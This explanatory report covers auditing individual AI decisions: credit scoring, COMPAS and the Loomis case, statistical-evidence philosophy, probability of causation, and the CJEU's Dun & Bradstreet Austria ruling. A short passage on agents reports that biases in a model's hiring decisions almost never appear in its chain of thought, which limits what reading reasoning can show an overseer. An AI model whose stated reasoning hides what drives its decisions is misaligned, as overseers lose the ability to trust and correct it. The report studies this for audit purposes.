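# When auditing a single high-stakes AI decision needs evidence about that case, and when statistics suffice

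## What an audit of one decision can ask, and what evidence can answer it

Auditing an AI system means checking what it does against some standard, such as a law, a promise its operator made, or the facts. Banks, employers, welfare offices and software companies now leave many decisions to AI. The people who oversee these decisions (regulators, courts, company safety teams, sometimes the person affected) can investigate a single case or count errors over thousands, and which of these helps depends on what they want to know.

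Suppose a loan applicant fills in a form, the bank adds what it has on file, and a computer program turns all of it into a score of 0.73. The bank lends only above 0.80, so it refuses her. Its letter gives two reasons, a short credit history and high debts relative to income. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a paper on the rights of people whom algorithms turn down, uses a very similar case.

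The program is a *model*, here a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of past borrowers. Its inputs, called *features*, are facts about the applicant such as income, debts and years of credit history. Its output is the *score*, which we will treat as the estimated probability that she will repay. The bank lends if the score is above the *threshold*, 0.80. In symbols, it lends if p̂(x) > τ, where x is the list of features, p̂ the model and τ the threshold. The bank chooses the threshold based on how many bad loans it is willing to accept, rather than estimating it from the data.

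The refusal raises at least five questions:

1. What data about her did the bank use, and what rule did it apply?
2. Was the decision right about her?
3. Which input made the difference?
4. Did the bank treat her worse because of a protected trait, such as her sex or ethnic origin?
5. How often does the system make this mistake?

Somebody with access to the bank's records can look up what data and rule it used. It is much harder to establish whether the decision was right, partly because "right" has two meanings here, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the bank cares about, which is whether she would have repaid. It is *epistemically correct* if the bank compares the true probability of repayment for people with her features to the threshold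 and acts accordingly.

A bank often applies its lending rule correctly and still refuses someone who would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 applicants each score 0.73, meaning a 73% chance of repaying, and their features warrant exactly that score. The bank's rule requires a higher score, so refusing all 1,000 is correct under the rule, even though about 730 of them would have repaid. Nobody will find out which ones, because a person who gets no loan has nothing to repay.

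The question of which input made the difference is about the model, so the answer is the same whether or not the information in her file is correct. Testing whether a protected trait affected the decision requires a comparison with a hypothetical case in which her finances are the same but her sex or ethnic origin is different. Finding out how often the system errs requires counting errors across many decisions, which can't be done from her file alone.

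### Evidence about the single case

*Instance-level evidence* is evidence about one particular decision, action or incident. The simplest kind is the record of the decision: the input feature values, the model version, the score and the threshold. An auditor can use a good record to establish what data and rule the bank used, but not whether the data were true. Freiesleben and colleagues mention credit histories with duplicate entries and public records that belong to someone else with the same name.

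An explanation of the output connects the score to the input features. *Local attribution* divides one output among those features (LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods). A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have lent if her debts had been $4,000 lower.

An auditor who can run the model can also test such a statement directly, by changing one input and rerunning the case. Stewart wants people to have a right to such tests, and points out that a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 can be tested exactly, while human judgement rarely can. If correcting the debt figure raises the score to 0.82, the incorrect figure changed the outcome.

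If a protected trait is in the input, an auditor can also test for discrimination by changing only that trait and rerunning the model to see whether the answer changes. A credit model usually has no feature for ethnic origin, so there is nothing to change, but a postcode may carry much of the same information. Freiesleben and colleagues note that leaving out protected traits is often not enough to prevent discrimination because of such stand-ins, or *proxies*.

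Outside facts about the person never reached the model. For example, she may have signed a contract for a better job last week. That bears on whether she would repay, but no feature covers it, so neither the record nor a rerun will reveal it.

An accurate explanation of a decision does not show that the decision was correct. Suppose the bank has put another woman's $9,000 debt on the applicant's file. "High debts relative to income" accurately explains the refusal, because the model did respond to the debt figure, but the refusal is still a mistake. Stewart distinguishes two questions, "Why this decision?" and "Was it correct?", and argues that research on algorithmic accountability has conflated them. Challenging a decision as incorrect in order to get it reversed is called *contestation*. The applicant contests the refusal if she says "that debt is not mine", but not if she accepts it,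 pays off debts and applies again in the hope of a better decision.

### Figures about many cases

*Population-level evidence* consists of figures about many decisions or runs. One such figure is the error rate, the share of decisions that turn out wrong. For loans, it helps to separate borrowers who default from refused applicants who would have repaid. The bank can count the first group from its records, but it has to estimate the size of the second unless it lends to some people below the threshold and tracks whether they repay.

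A model is *calibrated* if each score roughly matches the share of people with that score who repay. For example, about 73% of people with a score of 0.73 should repay. Auditors also compute approval rates, error rates and calibration separately for men and women, or for ethnic groups. They can then find gaps that no single file would reveal, including those caused by proxies for sex or ethnicity.

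Whether such a gap counts as evidence of discrimination depends partly on the law, which can change. Regulators in the United States used to look for *disparate impact*, meaning a practice that falls harder on one group whether or not anybody intended it. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, gave up using statistical analyses of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. Even before then, the Bureau had begun looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as the law firm Venable reports in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The same gap in approval rates may therefore carry little weight with this regulator now, and someone who suspects a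 biased model has to find out what the lender intended.

### Many groups and many models for one person

The repayment rate for people like the applicant depends on who counts as like her, so a population figure of 73% does not by itself mean that her chance of repaying is 73%. Suppose she is self-employed and has not missed a payment in five years. Of the bank's past self-employed borrowers, 72% repaid. Of all its past borrowers with no missed payments, 91% did. Only 20 past borrowers fit both descriptions, and 16 of them repaid. That is 80%, exactly on the threshold, and one more repayment would have made it 85%.

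This is the *reference class problem*, which arises because one person belongs to many groups with different rates. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces it to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Narrowing the group does not solve the problem, because a description that includes everything about a person fits only that person, leaving no rate to measure. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year and finds that the answer depends on which facts about Sam one uses. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) argues, roughly correctly, that nobody can measure an individual probability, but that the average over a large enough group is measurable, and a model whose predictions miss that average must be wrong.

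This is a practical concern in medicine as well as a philosophical one. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews medical risk models and warns doctors that valid methods may give very different results for the same patient. The problem also affects calibration. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* argues that, unless prediction is perfect, everyone belongs both to groups for which the scores are calibrated and to groups for which they are not.

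Even when the list of features is fixed in advance, two equally accurate models can disagree about the applicant. Suppose each gets 90 of 100 past borrowers right, but they err on different people. Then they disagree about 20 of the 100, and the accuracy figure gives no reason to prefer either model. The applicant may also be someone they disagree about, with a score of 0.73 from the model the bank installed and 0.84 from one it could just as well have installed. *Predictive multiplicity* is the existence of several equally accurate models that decide the same person's case differently. It can result from a change as small as using different random numbers to start the training.

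Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, used American data on reoffending to measure how often models of similar accuracy disagree about individuals. They took a model and searched for others whose accuracy was within 1% of it. One of these reversed the prediction for 17% of people. In data on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people received a different prediction from at least one of the other models. In one example, an analyst could also produce conflicting explanations for 44% of the predictions, each true of a model with similar accuracy.

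Disagreement among good models is a reason to doubt a decision, but agreement is only limited evidence that the decision is right. Models can agree and all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. If they all use the same file and it lists a false debt, they will probably all be wrong.

### Agents, and answers that change from run to run

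Many AI decisions are very different from a score computed by a formula. An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or submitting forms. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". The agents in this report run on language models, which produce text piece by piece. Many of these models write out some reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act.

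An agent's *transcript* is the record of its inputs, written reasoning, actions and results. An auditor uses it in the same way as the bank's file on the loan, and it has the same weakness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The auditor has to check the airline's database to find out whether the reservation exists.

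The guide also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the scoring counted the run as a failure. The mistake can be seen by reading that run, but not from the tally. An error rate is calculated from verdicts on single cases, so it includes any mistakes in those verdicts.

Agents are also harder to audit because they may decide the same case differently on a second run. An ordinary credit model that gives a set of features a score of 0.73 today will give identical features the same score next month, unless the bank has replaced the model. A language model usually picks each *token* (a word or piece of a word) at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. Operators can set the model to always take the most likely token, but its answers may still vary.

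*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces differences between a model's answers to identical requests, even with random sampling turned off, mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and the number of requests a server handles together affects that order. With sampling off, the company sent a model 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company kept the order of addition the same, all 1,000 texts were identical.

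A fix like that helps anyone reconstructing an incident because it makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't show how close the model came to doing something else. Auditors can study that by *resampling*, which means running a model many times from the same point of the same case, often with one detail changed, to see how often it acts the same way.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of thought is only one of many the model could have produced. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, a job description and a résumé and asked whether to interview the candidate, running each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts, which they chose because the answers varied, the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average. At that rate, two runs of the same prompt disagree about half the time. So an auditor who changes the name on the résumé, reruns the prompt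 once and gets a no instead of a yes has learned almost nothing about the effect of the name. Running the prompt 100 times with each name would test that effect. Reading the chain of thought is a poor substitute because, according to Macar and colleagues, such biases almost never appear in it.

Resampling falls between the two kinds of evidence. It produces a rate, as population-level evidence does, but from reruns of a single event. An auditor can use it to learn whether the original action was typical of the model in that situation or a fluke, but still needs the transcript and outside facts to establish what the agent did the first time. Anthropic, which has used resampling on its own security incidents, cautions that edited transcripts and simulated replies cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

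## What group figures prove about one person

A risk score compares one person with many others, and courts have had to decide how much that comparison should count in the person's own case. The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report officials prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts whether an offender will commit more crimes.

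COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to score the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

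### What Loomis could check, and what the court allowed

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and that he could not check COMPAS because Northpointe kept its formula secret. But the report listed 21 questions with the answers COMPAS had used, so he could point out any errors in them. The answers included 12 previous arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole.

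Loomis could not find out how much weight COMPAS gave each answer or whom it had compared him with. His expert witness pointed out that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also thought COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men, and neither side could check.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis had been able to check the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score. That reasoning seems generous to the state, since a badly chosen weight can distort a score as much as a false answer can. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had learned little. The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

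The court limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may use them to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, to help decide whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether someone is supervised in the community. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

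Sentencing reports that contain COMPAS scores must now carry written warnings, including one that nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population. A New York study found the program's accuracy satisfactory, but a 2007 study for California's prisons found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A second California study, in 2010, concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although the program's violence score fell short of the conventional standard.

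Another warning is that the scores can identify "groups of high-risk offenders", but not "a particular high-risk individual". The court gave the example of a young, unemployed man who was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision before. He will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent.

Taken literally, this warning is too strong. A judge can learn from a high score that the man belongs to a group whose members reoffend more often than most. How much that reveals about him depends on the group's reoffending rate. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen 2021) cites an audit of COMPAS in which 61% of the people rated high-risk were arrested again. Of those rated highly likely to be arrested for a violent crime, only 20% were. Knowing that second figure would help a judge more than a general caution about groups. The judge's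 own impression that a man with Loomis's record is a bad risk also depends on how other people with such records have behaved, and usually nobody has tested that impression.

The court also relied on the sentencing judge's later claim that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. That may be true, but the judge had named the scores as a reason when passing sentence, and nobody could repeat the hearing without them to check. Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court in October 2016, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records, and the Court declined to hear the case the following June.

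### Two cab companies and a prison yard

Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about group figures in court long before COMPAS. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes an invented case in which Mrs Smith is driving home at night when a cab weaves towards her. She swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs. She could see that the other vehicle was a cab, but not its colour. The town has two cab companies, and Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs on the road that night, so the probability that a Red Cab driver caused the crash is 0.6. A civil claim only has to be more probable than not, but most people are still uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay.

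Group figures can seem insufficient to convict someone even when they make guilt very probable. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, starts with a case he credits to the legal scholar Charles Nesson. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the guard. One takes no part, and no evidence shows which one. Hank was in the yard, so the probability that he is guilty is 0.99, but most scholars would not convict him. They would generally accept the word of a witness who is right 95% of the time and says that Hank joined in, even though that testimony on its own makes his guilt less probable than the headcount does.

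Thomson's explanation is that people want *individualised evidence*, meaning evidence causally connected to the particular event. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the crash. If a drunk driver in a red cab had hit a parked car four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has no such connection to what happened to Mrs Smith.

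Thomson admits that this evidence need not make guilt more probable, and eyewitnesses can be unreliable. But it provides some protection against being right by luck. Suppose Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, and Alfred tells him to throw them away because "I know you are going to lose". Bert probably will lose, but he can still complain about the advice, because Alfred knew only the odds and spoke as if he had inside information. A jury's verdict has graver consequences than Alfred's remark, since other people will punish the defendant because of it. Thomson sympathises with those who think it unjust to convict when only luck would make the verdict true.

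Statistics can pass this test. Thomson's example is a man who says an organisation refused him a job because of his race, and shows that the racial makeup of its workforce is very different from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the gap and the refusal, so the figures count as individualised evidence. The same reasoning applies when one faulty rule in a program produces thousands of refusals, which is why courts can sometimes decide such cases together. The inference can still be wrong, because an employer who discriminates may have turned this man down for some other reason.

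The causal test is also less clear-cut than the cab case suggests. If Hank had refused to join the attack, 98 prisoners would have been guilty instead of 99. So his choice causally affects the statistic, though only slightly.

### Would the court have decided differently if the facts had been different?

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replace the causal connection with a counterfactual one. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Suppose a bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. If it had been someone else's bus, she would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. Now suppose there is no witness, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. A court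 that relied on this figure would blame Blue Bus even if someone else's bus had caused the harm, because Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

Lotteries work the same way. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets and hasn't seen the result doesn't know that she lost. If she looks up the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, because the newspaper would probably have shown it if she had won. This is true even if the chance of a misprint makes her just as likely to be wrong as she was before.

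Sensitivity explains the intuition fairly well, but Enoch and colleagues do not think it justifies courts' reluctance to rely on statistics. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. In one, courts convict only when they have knowledge, or something close to it. In the other, courts meet a lower philosophical standard but convict fewer innocent people. They call choosing the first "knowledge fetishism". Courts that exclude good statistics for the sake of knowledge will make more mistakes, and innocent people will suffer as a result.

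Enoch and Fisher justify requiring sensitivity by appealing to incentives, adapting Chris Sanchirico's argument about character evidence. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or sneak in. If 98% of the crowd have sneaked in, and courts convict on that figure alone, he will be punished whatever he does, so the law gives him no reason to buy a ticket. It can influence him only if his own choice affects whether he is punished, which is what sensitivity requires of the verdict. *Sense and “Sensitivity”* concludes that whether courts admit statistical evidence should depend on the type of offence.

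This argument is strong in the stadium case but weaker elsewhere. Few people know how courts treat statistics, and most prisoners have other reasons not to kill a guard. Enoch and colleagues accept that the argument covers only some cases, and they see no practical reason to exclude statistics where the incentives are missing or other benefits outweigh them.

The argument carries over to some automated decisions. A lender that scores each applicant's own payment record gives people a reason to pay their bills on time, while one that refuses everybody in a postcode gives the people there no such reason. This objection to statistics mostly disappears for a program that looks for disease in medical scans, because there is hardly any behaviour to encourage.

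### Accuracy over many cases, and the person who is an exception

Sensitivity concerns one imagined case in which the facts were different. We can also judge whether evidence tracks the truth by how often it leads to correct decisions over many cases, as doctors do with a medical test. In the prison yard case, convicting all 100 prisoners gives 99 correct verdicts and one wrong one, while acquitting them all gives the reverse. By this measure, even someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should prefer convicting them all.

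How well evidence separates the guilty from the innocent also depends on who was under suspicion to begin with. Suppose the attackers could have been anyone in the prison yard or any of the 9,900 people in the nearby town. Then "he was in the yard" is excellent evidence, because it clears 9,900 innocent people and wrongly picks out only one. It seems worthless in the original story because everyone outside the yard has already been ruled out.

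This is a good reply to anyone who thinks statistics can't track the truth. It also seems the right way to choose between procedures, such as two methods of screening tax returns. It is a weaker reply to the innocent prisoner, who objects that the court didn't try to distinguish him from the other 99. Whether his objection should succeed depends on how much a mistake would harm him and whether anyone could have found better evidence.

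Holm disagrees, and applies the puzzle to algorithms. He argues that a bank should lend to people who will repay, so it needs to be justified in believing that this applicant will repay. A purely statistical prediction cannot justify that belief, so the bank should not decide on the prediction alone. In one of his examples, a county uses an algorithm to screen calls about child mistreatment. Hannah's case scores 3 out of 10, meaning that three in ten children with similar records are being mistreated, and nobody visits her.

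The example is disturbing, but a county that can't visit every child has to choose among them somehow, and waiting for better evidence is also a choice. Holm also groups very different kinds of prediction together. One of his other examples is a program that checks images of a diabetic patient's retinas for signs of eye disease. Holm calls its output purely statistical because it compares the patient's images with other people's. But the disease causes the marks on this patient's retinas, and the retinas would probably look different without it. By both Thomson's test and the sensitivity test, that is individualised evidence.

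It helps to look at which inputs an algorithm uses, as well as whether it uses statistics. An applicant's postcode would be the same whether or not she was going to repay a loan. Her record of late payments is more closely connected to repayment, because the same habits or money troubles may explain both. COMPAS uses both kinds of input. Whatever led to Loomis's 12 arrests might also lead to another crime, as in Thomson's example of a drunk driver who crashes twice. His gender places him in a group that commits more crime on average, but it gives no information about what he has done.

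Jorgensen argues from fairness that the right to be "treated as an individual" permits some statistical prediction. On this view, the right protects people from bearing extra burdens because of what others have done. Jorgensen sets three conditions for using a factor to predict crime: people must be able to control it, they must be able to find out that officials use it, and they must benefit enough to outweigh any extra burden they can't avoid. An offender's neighbourhood or schooling often fails the first condition, and a secret formula fails the second even if people can control every input.

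Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) that a rule's high accuracy is not enough reason to presume that it suits a particular person. Before applying the rule, a decision-maker should take care, in proportion to the harm a mistake could do, to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. This means considering how well the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction is, and how much harm could result. A quick check may be enough for a minor decision. In Hank's case the harm would be very great, and nobody has done anything to exclude the possibility that he is the innocent one.

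This seems the most useful of these proposals for an auditor because it doesn't require a sharp line between statistical and individualised evidence, though it leaves open how much checking is enough.

### The probability that a tool caused a refusal

Hank's case is about whether he did something. In many complaints about an AI system, the person already knows what happened and wants to know whether the system caused it. Statisticians have studied this problem in cases about harmful drugs. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) discusses benfluorex, which the French company Servier sold as a diabetes drug under the name Mediator. In 2010 a French health agency attributed about 500 deaths over thirty years to the drug. One study of over a million diabetics found that those taking it were 3.1 times as likely to be hospitalised with heart valve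 disease.

Suppose a woman with heart valve disease sues the company. Her expert can testify that the drug causes the disease in general, but the court has to decide whether it caused hers. Dawid and colleagues call the first question one about the *effects of causes* and the second one about the *causes of effects*. Before Ann takes an aspirin for a headache, she can ask how likely it is to help. Suppose a trial finds that 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without. That is enough to answer her question. Once she has taken the aspirin and the headache has gone, she can ask whether the aspirin was the reason. The same trial only partly answers this, because some people recover without aspirin and she may be one of them.

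The *probability of causation* is the chance that an outcome would not have happened to this person without the exposure, given that both occurred. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, write it using two potential outcomes. R₁ is what happens to the person with the exposure and R₀ is what happens without it, where 1 means that the outcome occurs and 0 that it does not. E is 1 if the person was exposed. Then

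PC = P(R₀ = 0 | E = 1, R₁ = 1).

Nobody can observe both R₁ and R₀ in the same patient, so even a perfect trial usually gives a range for PC instead of a single value. With RR, the *risk ratio*, standing for the outcome's frequency among exposed people divided by its frequency among unexposed people, the range is

max{0, 1 − 1/RR} ≤ PC ≤ min{1, P(no outcome | unexposed) / P(outcome | exposed)}.

To see where these limits come from, suppose a benefits agency assigns claimants at random to an automated tool or to human assessors. The tool refuses 30% of its claimants, and the assessors refuse 12% of theirs. Because the assignment was random, we can treat the two groups as alike. So out of 100 similar claimants, the tool would refuse about 30 and the assessors about 12.

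We don't know how many of the 12 people the assessors would have refused are also among the 30 the tool refused. If all 12 are, the assessors would have approved the other 18, so the tool caused 18 of the 30 refusals, or 0.60. If none are, the tool caused all 30. For a claimant the tool refused, the probability that it caused the refusal is therefore between 0.60 and 1.

| Refused by the tool | Refused by assessors | Risk ratio | Probability of causation |
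|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

In a civil case, the claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not. The first row is enough for that, because any risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of causation above one half. A ratio below 2 doesn't necessarily defeat the claim, though lawyers sometimes assume it does. In the second row, the tool may have caused anywhere from a third to all of its refusals, and the figures aren't enough to determine the share.

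The third row has the same risk ratio, but here the figures are enough to decide the claim. When the tool refuses 90 people out of 100 and the assessors refuse 60, at least 50 people must be on both lists. At most 40 of the tool's 90 refusals (0.44) can then be due to the tool, so a claimant with no other evidence would lose.

### What has to be true before the figures apply to her

The range depends on two strong assumptions. The first is no *confounding*, meaning that nothing that influenced who went to the tool also influenced who would be refused. Random assignment ensures this in the trial, but it must also hold for the claimant. If officials sent her to the tool because her claim looked doubtful, a human assessor might well have refused her too. The second assumption is that she is comparable to the people in the trial, given everything known about her. Figures from healthy young claimants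 may be a poor guide to what would have happened to a disabled woman of sixty.

Benfluorex shows how hard these conditions are to meet. If 3.1 were the right risk ratio for the woman in court, the probability that the drug caused her disease would be at least 0.68. But patients and their doctors chose who took the drug, and the researchers could adjust only roughly for other differences between the groups. In another study, 19 of 27 patients with valve disease had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of 54 patients without the disease. Because the researchers selected people by whether they were already ill, they could not calculate how often people who took the drug became ill. They could calculate the odds ratio, but it is close to the risk ratio only if the disease is rare.

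Small samples add uncertainty. If the agency's tool had handled only 100 claimants, a measured refusal rate of 30% would be compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 40%, and the limits for the probability of causation would shift with the true rate.

More information can narrow the range. If the agency could show that the tool never approves a claim that the assessors would refuse, all 12 people must be among the 30, and the probability is exactly 0.60. Statisticians call this assumption *monotonicity*. An agency would need evidence for it, because tools and people often make different mistakes.

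Combining the trial with figures from ordinary operation can help even more. Dawid and colleagues describe a method for doing this by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl. Suppose that after the trial, officials choose which claims go to the tool and which go to human assessors, and the assessors' refusals make up 12% of all claims. The trial showed that the assessors would refuse 12% of all claims if they saw every one, so none of the claims sent to the tool are ones they would refuse. They would therefore have approved every claim that the tool refuses, and the probability of causation is 1.

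A claimant often doesn't know whether a tool handled her case. Suppose the agency sent half of its claims to the tool at random, and the refusal rate was 30% for those claims and 12% for the rest. The tool then made about 71% of the refusals. The probability that it handled her claim and caused the refusal is between 0.43 and 0.71, so it may no longer exceed one half. An agency record showing that the tool decided her claim would raise the lower limit back to 0.60.

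### Software can run the same case twice

With a patient like Ann, these limits are often the best anyone can do, because she can't go back to her headache and leave out the aspirin. An auditor of software can rerun the case with one input changed, if the operator has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model. Suppose the agency's tool refused a claimant whose file says she lives with a partner, and approves the claim once the auditor removes that entry. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same inputs, the auditor knows that the refusal depended on that entry and doesn't have to settle for a range of probabilities.

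To test whether an entry caused the refusal, the auditor has to decide what to change it to. Dawid and colleagues make the same point about Ann, who might otherwise have taken no aspirin, or three, or tried a wet towel instead. The choice is easy for a yes-or-no entry, such as whether the claimant has a partner. It is harder for income, because the tool might approve the claim at £900 a month and refuse it at £1,000. A finding that "income caused the refusal" means little unless it gives the actual income and the amount it was compared with.

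Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the claimant's file contains two errors, the partner and some savings that belong to someone else, and either is enough for a refusal. Correcting either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so an auditor who stopped there would conclude that neither error mattered, even though correcting both gets the claim approved.

If the answers vary from run to run, as an AI agent's do, the auditor has to run the tool repeatedly on the same file. Rerunning it also can't show what a human assessor would have decided. The agency could give the file to an assessor who hasn't seen it before, but another assessor might disagree.

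A rerun, like any accurate explanation, shows what affected the output but not whether the output was right. To find out whether the claimant lives with a partner, the auditor needs evidence from outside the program, such as a lease or a neighbour's statement.

In Loomis's case, anyone with access to COMPAS could have changed the entry for his gender and seen how much his scores changed. That test would have settled much of the argument about how the program treated men, but it would not have shown whether the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, or whether Loomis was going to commit another crime.

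## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Eric Loomis never learned how COMPAS weighed his answers, because Northpointe kept the formula secret and the Wisconsin court allowed it to. People in the European Union have a stronger claim to an explanation when a computer turns them down for credit. The leading case on what they can demand is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. It began with a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

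A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the courts identify only as CK, because it did not consider her creditworthy enough. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (formerly Bisnode Austria).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone and that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions a company needs to make to enter into a contract. The company must then let the person give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

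### A very good score and a refusal

The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and that she had a very good credit score, yet the phone operator had refused her a contract. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the administrative court in Vienna that later took on the case, thought this information was very likely false, because the operator had drawn the opposite conclusion from the rating it received. Other possible explanations are more innocent. The agency may have calculated several scores and told her about the wrong one, or the operator may have had rules of its own that a good score could not satisfy. CK could not tell which explanation was right without seeing what the agency had sent to the operator.

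The data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information. The agency appealed, arguing that its algorithm was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court gave the agency two weeks either to explain the logic or to give adequate reasons why it could not. The agency sent nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to enforce the ruling, but in January 2020 the city refused because it thought the agency had already complied. The Vienna court rejected this reasoning because an enforcing authority has no power to reconsider a final judgment.

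That left the court to work out what exactly the agency had to hand over. It appointed a university professor, who drew up a list:

- the data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value (if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points, for instance, where that band begins and ends)

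CK could use this information to recalculate her score, but a match would be weak evidence that the formula was the real one. If her score was 40 and the agency used three factors, it would be easy to invent weights that turn almost any three values into 40. A company that wanted to mislead her could therefore give her a false formula that produced the right score. To guard against this, the professor also asked for at least 100 other people's scores, calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's. The agency would have to show its working for all of them, or for at least 25 that the court picked. An invented formula would be very unlikely to fit them all. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

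This check seems sensible, and it uses other people's files for an unusual purpose. The 100 scores would test whether the agency really used the formula it gave CK, so they would be evidence about a single decision rather than about how often the agency is right. But those 100 people have privacy rights too, and the agency regarded the formula as a trade secret. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

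### What the agency has to explain

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the agency used. The agency must provide it even if its calculations are complicated.

Sending CK the algorithm would not be enough, because the judges thought that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible. Most customers could do little with a formula. The professor considered it indispensable, but he was thinking of an expert who wants to check the agency's account, which is hard to do without the formula.

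The agency does not necessarily have to give CK the full algorithm, but nothing in the ruling forbids it from doing so, and a court may still want to see the algorithm. The title of a Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, is therefore too strong in its machine-translated English.

As a simpler option, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an address in the next district, your score would have been high enough". CDBF considers this a good method, and customers can understand it. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose which change to describe, and the ruling doesn't settle who. If changing either CK's address or her age would have got her the contract, a company that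 would rather not talk about age can truthfully mention only the address.

The judges also addressed the very good score. If the agency produced a different profile for the operator, CK has a right to see it, and the agency must explain why it differs from the result it gave her. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for her, because a general account of the agency's methods could easily leave the contradiction unexplained.

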